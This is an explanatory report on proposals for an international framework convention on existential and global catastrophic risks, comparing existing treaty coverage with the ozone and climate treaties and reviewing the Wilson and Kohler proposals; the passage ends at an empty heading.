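# Proposals for a Framework Convention on Existential and Global Catastrophic Risk

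## The risks in question and the law that covers them now

Several scholars and organisations have proposed that states agree on one treaty against the worst disasters that could befall humanity, whatever their cause. It would cover both engineered pathogens and asteroid impacts, whereas existing law deals with each danger separately, if at all. The Regulatory Institute, which researches how to write good regulation, has drafted such a treaty, the Convention on Existential Risks. The institute argues, among other things, that treaties take years to negotiate and new technology can create a new danger at any moment, so a treaty written in general terms would already be in place when one appeared.

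A framework convention is a more modest model. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes it as a two-step process. States first agree on aims, general duties and institutions, then later add detailed rules in separate treaties called protocols. Most proposals so far go well beyond the first step.

### Which risks count

A *global catastrophic risk* is one that could plausibly kill 10 per cent or more of the world's people. Nuclear war is the usual example. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests everywhere, and *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of up to 5 billion deaths from hunger. According to the same paper, COVID-19 killed around 0.1 per cent of the world's population, so a catastrophe at the 10 per cent threshold would be about a hundred times deadlier. Even the influenza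 of 1918, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, according to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). Those who use the 10 per cent threshold admit that it is arbitrary, and some researchers set it elsewhere.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One example is an asteroid impact that would leave no survivors. Existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as the loss of a tenth of its population.

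A *hazard* is the direct source of harm, such as a virus. Disaster researchers also look at exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm), because a hazard alone does not make a catastrophe. The same virus does far more damage where hospitals are few and warnings come late.

Stauffer and colleagues wrote a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, on which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They asked experts about 302 hazards that the two organisations had already listed, and used 254 responses. They then picked the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most. For war between states, 26 respondents said it could escalate that far and none said it could not. Respondents were divided on flash floods, with 38 saying they could and 39 saying they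 could not.

The ten were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also pointed to two dangers missing from the list of 302, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Stauffer and colleagues treat both mainly as making other hazards worse.

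Membership of this list means little, because the survey measured agreement without weighting for severity, and a hazard needed only five responses to qualify. That may be why the list includes algal blooms but not asteroids, which were among the 302. The briefing's account of what such hazards have in common is more useful. They cross borders, hit many systems at once and overwhelm the services meant to respond, whereas governments have mostly prepared for events of known frequency and manageable size.

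### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind them. A state that signs declares that it means to join, and from then on it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. It formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has approved. Even then, its duties begin only when the treaty enters into force, which typically requires a set number of ratifications. A treaty does not bind states that stay out, unless a rule in it is so widely accepted that it has become customary law, which binds every state. The 1925 prohibition on using chemical and biological weapons in war has become such a rule.

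Treaties can take a long time to enter into force. In 1997 states adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for developed countries, but it did not enter into force until 2005. A 2012 amendment extended those targets to 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The Pandemic Agreement has stalled at an earlier step. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. WHO describes it as a legally binding instrument, but it does not bind any state yet, because states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In November 2026 they were still negotiating the annex and aimed to put it to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate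 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

A declaration needs none of these steps, because it creates no legal duty. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* reports that the UN General Assembly adopted one on pandemics in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. It calls for stronger cooperation, but even the governments that voted for it are not legally required to act.

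Governments can ignore even binding law. The International Health Regulations oblige states to prepare for outbreaks and report them, but Sundaram and Mani cite a finding that many countries applied them only in part, did not know them well or deliberately disregarded them. They also discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to disarm. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcement, but the same five states hold vetoes there, and the Council has never used its powers to enforce that commitment.

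### What existing law covers, hazard by hazard

The widest survey of these arrangements is *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a reprint of a report they wrote in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on catastrophic risk. Rhodes and Kemp set out the main treaties, international bodies, expert networks and campaigns for each of eight hazards, then assessed what the whole set covers and leaves out. They included expert networks because some hazards have little else. They also examined ecological collapse and inequality as drivers, meaning conditions that make catastrophe more likely.

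They chose representative institutions rather than trying to list them all. They gave no formula for measuring the size of a gap, so the ratings are their own informed judgement. The table shows the position as they found it in 2019.

| Hazard | Covered in 2019 | Missing in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Treaties on arsenals, proliferation and testing; international inspections | Cuts deep enough to rule out nuclear winter; preparation for the aftermath |
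| Climate change | The 1992 climate convention, Kyoto and Paris; regular scientific assessment | Strong compliance; a response to tipping points; limits on fossil fuel extraction |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Bans on both kinds of weapon; International Health Regulations | Verification of the biological ban; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Asteroid impact | Detection, tracking, warning and research on deflection | Preparedness for an impact that nobody manages to prevent |
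| Super-volcanic eruption | Expert networks that share observations | A global body with a mandate; common alert levels; preparedness |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | A ban on hostile use; non-binding decisions on other uses | Binding rules on almost all research and deployment |
| AI | Voluntary principles; self-regulation by companies | Any direct international law on highly capable AI; rules on autonomous weapons; effective rules on cyberwarfare |
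| Unknown risks | Some foresight work; disease surveillance that might catch a new threat | An established way to identify new dangers |

There is no shortage of treaties on nuclear weapons and climate change. States have made real cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but in 2019 Rhodes and Kemp saw no sign that the nuclear powers would move significantly towards disarmament in the coming decades. They also found that the 2015 Paris Agreement added only one binding duty to the 1992 climate convention, to submit a pledge every five years. Each state decides what to pledge. Climate law also focuses on the average outcome, and nothing in it makes states act faster as a tipping point (a threshold past which a change becomes self-sustaining) comes near. To fill this gap, Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly increase action once warning signs appeared.

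International law bans both chemical and biological weapons outright, but the chemical ban had far more oversight. The body that oversees it had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological ban had a support unit of three people and no inspections. Attempts to negotiate a verification system for the biological ban failed in the early 2000s.

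International cooperation is stronger on asteroids than on volcanoes, even though super-volcanic eruptions are more likely than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Rhodes and Kemp put the eruptions at roughly one in 17,000 years and the impacts at one in several hundred thousand. Space agencies track asteroids, share their data openly and report to a UN committee, while no global body oversees the world's volcano observatories, and one international database allows new data to be withheld for two years. Smaller eruptions also matter. Stauffer and colleagues give a one in six chance per century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, enough to cool the planet's surface and damage harvests. They found no global fund specifically for preparing for extreme eruptions.

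Part of the explanation is surely that engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody can stop an eruption. But that makes it more important to prepare for the aftermath. Asteroid impacts, eruptions and nuclear war could all cause global cooling and crop failure, and Rhodes and Kemp found that the response to any of them would depend largely on the general system for disasters. At the UN, that means the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, a non-binding set of priorities and targets for 2015 to 2030. Both deal mainly with more ordinary natural disasters. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or the job of foreseeing them.

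Rhodes and Kemp found that the two drivers were governed little better. They found no explicit international governance of inequality in wealth or income, and no overarching treaty on freshwater, nitrogen or phosphorus. The exception was ozone depletion, which they judged to be governed effectively by the Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol.

### What has changed since 2019

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021 and had 68 parties by November 2022, none of them nuclear-armed. The United States and Russia together hold close to 90 per cent of the world's warheads. In May 2025 Sundaram and Mani counted only one remaining nuclear arms agreement between the two countries, New START, which capped both arsenals. It reached its expiry date in February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension. In January 2026 the United States also left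 the Paris Agreement on climate change for the second time.

The Pandemic Agreement looks like the biggest change to the 2019 map, but the map's entry on pandemics largely stands until the agreement enters into force. The International Health Regulations, which states amended in 2024, remain the main binding instrument. The biological weapons ban still had no verification system when Sundaram and Mani reviewed it. It does allow states to complain to the Security Council, and Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of violations. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. The episode did not settle what would happen if a complaint were well founded and the accused state held a veto.

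Asteroid monitoring has worked in a real case. In late 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that they then believed had a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. This crossed the threshold for the International Asteroid Warning Network to act, so it shared information with governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025. NASA had already shown in 2022, with its DART spacecraft, that a collision can change an asteroid's path. Neither event did much to improve preparedness, the weaker half of the entry, although Sundaram and Mani report that specialists are working towards a disaster management group.

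The AI entry is the most out of date. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention could apply to the development of the most advanced models, but it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, so it does little about autonomous weapons. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that existing regulation handles separate problems such as consumer safety and privacy and does not address the threat to humanity's existence. This still looks right about treaties but is too strong as a claim about all regulation. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has obliged developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic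 risks", which include a loss of human control over AI.

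## How a framework convention works: the ozone and climate treaties

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2008), in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, describe a framework convention as a way of structuring an agreement, not a distinct legal category. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not define the term. A treaty's title is also a poor guide to how it works. The Council of Europe calls its AI treaty a framework convention, but the standard example of the method, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, does not have "framework" in its title.

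### What counts as a framework convention

Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention by three elements. It is generally open to all states. It is "law-making", meaning that each party must perform its duties even if others neglect theirs. And it starts a two-step process of convention and protocols. Many ordinary treaties are also law-making and open to all, so the two-step process is the distinctive element. As a rough test, a treaty is not a framework convention if it could do its job without any further agreement among the parties.

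A comprehensive treaty, unlike a framework convention, already contains the rules for its subject. Phelan and Pillai (2021), in *International Health Law in Perspective*, compared the two designs for a possible pandemic treaty. They thought a comprehensive treaty would settle difficult details while governments were still paying attention, but that some states might stay out over a single clause despite supporting the rest. Their example is the treaty banning landmines, which had 164 parties but lacked most of the permanent members of the Security Council. They add that it still achieved a good deal.

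An umbrella declaration, such as the UN General Assembly's declaration on pandemics, may be as broad and as generally worded as a framework convention, but only the convention creates binding duties, even if they are vague.

Abbott and colleagues see the framework convention as one of three ways to build cooperation gradually. States can start with a detailed, non-binding text and make it binding later. They can start with a demanding, binding treaty among a few countries and then recruit more. Or they can start with a framework convention, which is binding and has many members but requires little of them.

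Treaties do not always fit one type. WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a framework for continuing talks, according to ASIL's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, and its negotiators expected protocols on matters such as advertising and smuggling. But the convention itself already includes measures to reduce tobacco demand and supply, so it would do a fair amount even without protocols. Villalobos and Maas call this kind of treaty a hybrid. Another hybrid is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, in which states agreed on detailed transport rules and left liability for later.

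### The usual parts

The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* has much the same structure as the climate convention that states adopted seven years later, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

| Part | What it does | Ozone convention | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fixes the aim of the convention and its protocols | Protect health and the environment from changes to the ozone layer | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate |
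| Principles | Guide later negotiations, especially over who should do what | In the preamble only | A separate article |
| General duties | Bind the parties at once, in broad terms | Take "appropriate measures"; do research; share information | Publish emission inventories; cooperate on policy and technology |
| Conference of the parties | Reviews progress; adopts protocols and amendments | Sets its own timetable | Normally meets every year |
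| Secretariat | Organises meetings; prepares and passes on reports | The UN Environment Programme, at first on an interim basis | A dedicated secretariat |
| Scientific body | Advises the parties on the evidence | None in the treaty, but the conference can create one or consult outside bodies | A permanent advisory body, which draws on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Rules for change | Let the parties add to the treaty or revise it | Protocols, amendments and annexes | Protocols, amendments and annexes |

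A framework convention's rules for change determine how easily it can grow. The ozone convention can grow through protocols, amendments and annexes. Only parties to the convention can join a protocol, and it binds only those that join. An amendment changes the convention itself. The parties try to agree on it by consensus and can fall back on a three-quarters vote, but it then needs ratification by three-quarters of them and binds only those that accept it. An annex binds every party that does not object within six months. This makes annexes by far the fastest route, but they can cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters.

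### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. By the 1980s, scientists had reason to think that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. These gases were used worldwide in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, and were popular because they were nonflammable and nontoxic, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

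States adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It required parties to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", each according to its means, but it set no limits on any chemical. Parties had to control activities only "should it be found" that these were damaging the ozone layer or likely to do so. An annex listed substances that might affect ozone, including CFCs, methane, hydrogen and water, in no order of priority. Parties also had to report on what they had done, but the convention left the form and frequency of the reports to later meetings.

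Only thirty months later, on 16 September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which had numbers in it. The original text, which the Official Journal of the European Communities printed in 1988, covered five CFCs and three halons (chemicals for fighting fires). Developed countries had to:

- hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989
- cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993
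- cut it to 50 per cent from July 1998
- hold their halon consumption at its 1986 level from 1992.

Similar limits applied to production, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries. The last CFC cut would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it, which required a two-thirds majority that also accounted for two-thirds of the parties' combined consumption.

Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Each limit applied to a weighted total for the whole group of chemicals:

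*calculated level = sum of (quantity of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)*

A chemical's ozone-depleting potential measures how destructive it is compared with CFC-11, which scores 1. CFC-115 scores 0.6. If a country used 100 tonnes of each, its calculated level would be 160, and a 20 per cent cut would bring it to 128. The country could make that cut by giving up 32 tonnes of CFC-11, about 53 tonnes of CFC-115, or a mix of the two. This let governments start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

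The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and they were later to ban imports of products containing those chemicals. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so those exports counted against its own allowance. A non-party could avoid the import bans only by showing that it was complying with the controls anyway, in which case it gained little by refusing to join.

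Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. In the 1987 text, the parties also promised to help these countries obtain substitutes, but they did not create a fund to pay for this. They added one, the Multilateral Fund, in the London Amendment (1990). Developed countries pay into it to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

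The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so minor users could not have started it on their own. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

### How a vote can tighten the controls

Most treaties change slowly, because each state has to ratify each change. The Montreal Protocol has a shortcut, the adjustment procedure, for tightening controls that already exist. It works as follows:

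1. At least every four years, the parties assess the controls, after panels of experts have reported on the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it also meets a second condition. In 1987 the condition was that the majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since the London Amendment it has needed a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
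4. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

States do not have to ratify an adjustment, and they cannot opt out of it. A government that cannot accept one has to leave the protocol, which it can normally do only after four years as a party and with a year's notice.

The parties used the procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the 1992 decision took effect for every party in September 1993, ten months after the meeting. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs in 2007. These chemicals had replaced CFCs in many uses but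 also damage ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

The shortcut does not cover new groups of chemicals. The parties have controlled those through amendments, which each state has to ratify. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five between 1990 and 2016. A treaty on catastrophic risk would face a greater difficulty, because an adjustment can only change an existing control. If the first treaty required only assessments and reports, a similar procedure could perhaps make the reports more frequent, but it could not produce limits on dangerous activities. Those limits would have to wait for a protocol, which each state would be free not to join.

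### The climate treaties

Governments disagreed from the start about whether a climate treaty should contain binding targets. The European side wanted them for industrialised countries, but the United States considered this too rigid. *'Incantatory' governance* recounts that Japan suggested a compromise called "pledge and review" in July 1991. Each country would choose its own commitments, and an international process would track whether it kept them.

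The negotiators of the climate convention had only 18 months, because the UN General Assembly wanted a text ready for signature at the Rio summit of 1992. They finished on 9 May, and the convention entered into force on 21 March 1994. It set no binding limits on emissions. Industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and developing countries accepted no such aim. But every party had to publish inventories of its emissions, and the conference of the parties could adopt stricter measures later.

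It did so in December 1997 with the Kyoto Protocol, which followed the European approach. Industrialised countries took on binding targets for 2008 to 2012, equal to a combined cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Like the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto could not enter into force until countries with a large share of the relevant emissions had ratified it, and without the United States this took until 2005.

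In December 2015, states adopted the Paris Agreement, which largely returned to Japan's idea by letting each state choose its own pledges. The agreement is not called a protocol, but it depends on the convention and its institutions in much the same way as one. It entered into force in November 2016.

Nearly every country has joined the climate treaties. The factsheet *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) lists 197 parties to the convention, 192 to the Kyoto Protocol and 191 to the Paris Agreement. The convention set general duties, Kyoto set binding targets for some countries, and Paris requires every country to set its own target, so the treaties did not get steadily stricter. More countries had to act under Paris than under Kyoto, but none had to meet a target that others had agreed to.

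### Why one tightened faster than the other

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate and could check production and trade figures fairly easily. The Centre for Public Impact puts production of ozone-depleting substances at 1.2 million tons. By contrast, burning fossil fuels released more than 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, from power stations, vehicles, factories and homes in every country.

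The companies also developed substitutes for most uses of CFCs within a few years. They could then sell these substitutes, which gave the largest of them a reason to accept controls that applied to all their competitors. Some substitutes caused new problems. HCFCs damage ozone, and HFCs, which do not, are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties later dealt with HCFCs through the 2007 adjustment and with HFCs through a 2016 amendment. In the 1990s, coal, oil and gas had no comparable replacement at a price that most governments would accept.

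The difference in cost probably mattered most. For most people, the end of CFCs meant a different gas in the refrigerator. The cost to developing countries was fairly small, so the Multilateral Fund could cover a large part of it. Deep cuts in carbon emissions required rebuilding energy systems, and the benefits would come over many decades and go largely to people in other countries.

Trade measures made it harder to stay out of the ozone treaty, while Kyoto and Paris contain no bans on trade with non-parties. The ozone bans would have been difficult to copy. A customs officer can stop a shipment of CFCs, or a refrigerator that contains them. The Montreal negotiators were much less sure about goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, and left the parties to determine whether banning those was feasible. Carbon dioxide poses this problem for almost everything in world trade, because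 the gas is emitted during production and isn't in the finished goods.

The voting rules reinforced these differences. The climate conference never agreed on a general rule for majority votes, so it works by consensus. Extending the Kyoto targets required an amendment that states had to ratify, so the 2012 extension entered into force only at the end of 2020. But the ozone procedure would probably not have solved this on its own. States accepted majority voting on CFCs when they could already roughly estimate what it might cost them, and they probably would not have accepted it for fossil fuels.

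Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Still, the contrast suggests that the protocols of a treaty covering every kind of catastrophe may not all develop at the same speed. Parties might quickly agree on a protocol for an activity with few producers and a cheap alternative, but fail for decades to agree on one for an activity that powerful states regard as essential.

### The theory behind starting small

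Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, explained the reasoning behind the method in a 1999 paper for WHO, which was then preparing its tobacco convention. Abbott and colleagues draw heavily on his paper. When a problem first appears, governments may not know how serious it is, what would fix it or who would bear the cost, so they are unwilling to make specific commitments. A convention with weak duties lets them acknowledge that the problem may exist and start studying it together.

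The research and reporting should then produce what Bodansky calls "cognitive consensus", a shared understanding of the facts. Regular meetings should also help build "normative consensus", agreement about what states ought to do. Abbott and colleagues add that governments come to trust one another as they work towards a common goal. They also cite an argument that if states skip this stage and go straight to a demanding treaty, they may make promises they do not mean.

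Once a framework convention has set up a conference and a secretariat, the parties can take further steps faster and at lower cost than if they had to organise a new negotiation each time. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, note that a permanent conference also assures each member of a place in future talks, which gives states a reason to join early even if the first treaty does very little.

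The ozone treaties are usually the main evidence for this account of framework conventions, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, even though research duties did come first and strict limits later. British scientists, who had been taking measurements in Antarctica since the 1950s, reported the most alarming discovery, the ozone hole there, in May 1985, two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention. The convention entered into force only in September 1988, a year after states adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its conference of the parties had therefore never met before the protocol was adopted, and no party had been under a legal duty to report anything. The negotiations before and after Vienna may well have built knowledge and trust, but the institutions that the convention created cannot have done so early enough to contribute to the protocol's adoption.

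The theory fits the years after 1987 better. As expert panels reported and the evidence improved, the parties met and repeatedly tightened the controls. But they already had binding limits by then, so much of the learning came after the strict rules.

States in the climate talks had the long period of shared study that proponents of the theory recommend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the science for them since before the 1992 convention, and almost all governments came to accept its main findings. That agreement was enough to produce Kyoto and Paris, but not binding cuts on the scale of the ozone controls. Some critics blame the step-by-step method itself for the delay. Agreement on the facts seems to help most when acting on them is cheap, or when the states that would have to pay can see a large benefit for themselves.

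## The conventions that have been proposed

Only a few people have proposed a convention covering many kinds of catastrophe. Day (2024), in *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a paper for the UN University, sorted the main proposals on catastrophic risk into three groups: a world government or other central body, a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and an envoy or office for future generations. None of the groups included such a convention. Day added that most of the boldest ideas had not got beyond academic centres. The proposed conventions have not either, and no government has opened negotiations on any of them.

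### Wilson's model treaty

The oldest and most detailed proposal is Grant Wilson's *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013), which called for a treaty on bioengineering, AI and nanotechnology. Wilson had trained as a lawyer and worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He explained what a model treaty should contain but did not draft its articles.

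His threshold for a global catastrophic risk is far below a tenth of humanity. He follows a rough guide under which an event that killed 10,000 people would not count and one that killed 10 million would. Ten million people were about 0.14 per cent of the world's population in 2013. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would roughly qualify, so the treaty would cover a good deal of research that could never threaten civilisation.

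Wilson considered bioengineering the only one of the three technologies that already posed such a risk. His main example was a 2011 experiment in which scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. He reviewed the treaties that touch on bioengineering, including the biological weapons ban, and concluded that none did enough.

Wilson wanted every state to join the treaty, because dangerous work could otherwise move to a country without rules. Richard Seed, an American physicist, had threatened, for example, to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. The treaty would start with the three technologies, which Wilson expected to overlap, and states could add others later without negotiating a new treaty.

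**Precaution.** Wilson based the treaty on the precautionary principle, the idea that states may or must act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Existing treaties apply this principle with different force. Under the climate convention, parties should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone measures, but this does not oblige them to take any. A World Trade Organization agreement treats precaution as an exception that lets a country restrict some imports on health grounds while the evidence is insufficient. Parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species must act in the interest of a species' conservation when they are unsure how a decision will affect it. Wilson wanted a similar duty for dangerous technologies.

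It would work in three steps:

1. A body of experts decides whether the available data give "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeds an acceptable level. Wilson borrowed this test from the European Commission.
2. If so, every party must apply the measures that the treaty or the experts prescribe, which could include a ban while research continues.
3. Anyone who wants to go on developing the technology has to rebut the concern.

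Wilson gives the example of swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found the robots' risks uncertain but worrying, states would have to restrict or prohibit them until the developers had justified them.

For some technologies, research cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe. Wilson suggested two ways to handle these. The experts could work out how to prevent the worst case, however unlikely, and states would have to follow their advice if the cost was modest and did not draw money away from other crucial investments. For example, the experts might call for a fail-safe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Alternatively, states could ban or restrict a technology until scientists showed how to keep the harm below a catastrophic level.

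The second option has no limit on cost, and a state might find it hard to get out of. Wilson would stop scientists from synthesising certain deadly viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine worked. But he also reports that many scientists thought creating the engineered H5N1 virus was necessary to develop a remedy. If they were right, such a ban could block the research needed to lift it.

Wilson proposes a body of experts with general regulatory authority in every member state, modelled on the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under the ozone and climate treaties, by contrast, scientists only advise governments. Depending on what the new treaty allowed, Wilson's body could require permits, set technical standards, demand impact statements, ban a technology, and hold violators liable even if nobody had been harmed. Its members would be scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society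 representatives from different parts of the world. States could overrule it by vote.

The EPA can regulate American companies because Congress gave it that power and American courts enforce its rules. Every party to Wilson's treaty would have to give similar force to the decisions of an international body.

**Review by courts.** Wilson thought ordinary courts were badly suited to these risks. Many US federal judges admit expert evidence only if it is testable, and they also consider whether scientists generally accept it. Nobody can test a theory about human extinction, and scientists rarely agree that a remote danger will materialise. Wilson therefore proposed that each state set up a "science court", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones. His alternative was an international court open to individual citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights,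 with the power to issue penalties and injunctions. For some activities, the developer would lose unless it could show that there was no unacceptable risk.

Wilson's case study was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. CERN's own scientists assessed its dangers and found no significant ones, other experts disagreed, and opponents failed to stop it in court. Wilson took this as evidence that scientists should not judge their own work and that courts could not provide the independent check. The case can equally be read as a warning about his remedy, because the collider has run for years without causing a catastrophe, and a court required to weigh untestable minority opinions might well have stopped it.

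Wilson wanted public opinion to strongly influence what level of risk is acceptable, which the treaty leaves open. A separate body would hold events around the world and report people's views to the experts, who would have to take them into account. The experts would also have to invite public comments before any major, non-urgent decision. Campaign groups could observe the conference of the parties, as they can under the endangered species treaty unless a third of the parties object. States and companies would have to report on their work, and the public would receive annual safety reports. These reporting duties are among the few parts of the plan that would fit easily into a thin treaty.

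**Scientists and laboratories.** Publicly and privately funded researchers would have to train in the risks of their field and follow a code of conduct. Wilson would have national bodies enforce these rules, similar to American bar associations, which lawyers must join and which require them to report serious misconduct by colleagues.

Laboratories above a certain level of danger would have to:

- register internationally and give notice of regulated work
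- open their records to international inspectors
- meet binding standards against accidents, break-ins and computer intrusion
- use the highest level of containment for the most dangerous pathogens.

Those that broke the rules would face substantial fines. Governments would be liable for any significant damage caused by their poor supervision, and would have to limit the number of such laboratories to what their regulators could oversee. Wilson also took up the Harvard biologist George Church's suggestion that machines for making DNA should require a licence, carry an electronic locator and have software that blocks dangerous sequences.

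**Publication.** Another body would decide when the risk of releasing scientific information outweighed the benefit. It could make authors remove sensitive details but could not suppress a whole paper. The US advisory board on biosecurity had recommended withholding the H5N1 methods from the public, but it could not legally enforce this. Two journals published revised versions of the research in 2012, after the board changed its advice.

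*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) soon added geoengineering to the list of technologies and reviewed the organisations that might host negotiations.

Many of Wilson's rules could have gone into separate protocols. Laboratory security, the sale of DNA machines and the censorship of scientific papers are different subjects, and a government might accept rules on one but refuse them on another. Under a single comprehensive treaty, a state that objected to the publication rules could end up outside the laboratory inspections too, a weakness that Phelan and Pillai saw in comprehensive treaties generally.

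### Kohler's agreement and the draft Convention on Existential Risks

Wilson named the technologies that his treaty would cover, while Kohler (2020), in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, left the parties to decide this as they went along. Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, published the essay in The Regulatory Review in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He pointed out that the new coronavirus could have been far worse, since a virus might kill everyone it infected.

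Kohler's agreement would contain:

- a way to identify "urgent" existential risks, by a qualified majority of either an expert panel or the parties' representatives
- a duty on each party to counter those risks within its territory
- a duty to seek help from other parties if it cannot do so alone
- a right for the other parties to compel a state that refuses to act.

Kohler accepted that the last two conflict with current international law. He saw the need for them mainly in biology, where one state's failure to act could make the danger much more expensive, or even impossible, for everyone else to deal with. A government might be slow to act, or too proud to accept foreign help with an outbreak it could not contain.

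A risk qualifies as "urgent" if the cost of reducing it, or of making societies more resilient to it, is rising rapidly, or if the risk is about to become unmanageable. An asteroid on course for Earth would surely qualify, because deflecting it becomes harder as the date approaches. A super-volcanic eruption might never qualify, because the chance of one is much the same each year and building up food reserves will probably not cost much more next year than now. Under this definition, worsening dangers take priority over steady ones, even if the steady ones are just as likely to kill.

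The agreement covers only existential risks, so it could also leave out a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. Kohler used climate change as his example of an urgent risk but admitted that people dispute whether it is existential. The parties could easily end up arguing at their first vote about what the agreement covers.

The Regulatory Institute wants its draft Convention on Existential Risks to permit much more intrusive international measures than ordinary risk treaties, which respect each state's control over its own territory. It thinks governments may give up more sovereignty to prevent extinction than to prevent lesser dangers.

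The institute is also concerned about places that no state controls in practice. Modern gene editing does not need a large facility, so a laboratory could operate on a ship registered in a weak state or on a platform in shallow international waters. The institute therefore wants surveillance to extend to the oceans, which would be a large undertaking because most of the ocean lies outside the zones that states claim.

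The institute calls its text a preliminary draft and has invited comments. It has also asked others to lobby for the convention or to set up an organisation that would, because it is not in a position to do this itself.

### The Earth System Treaty

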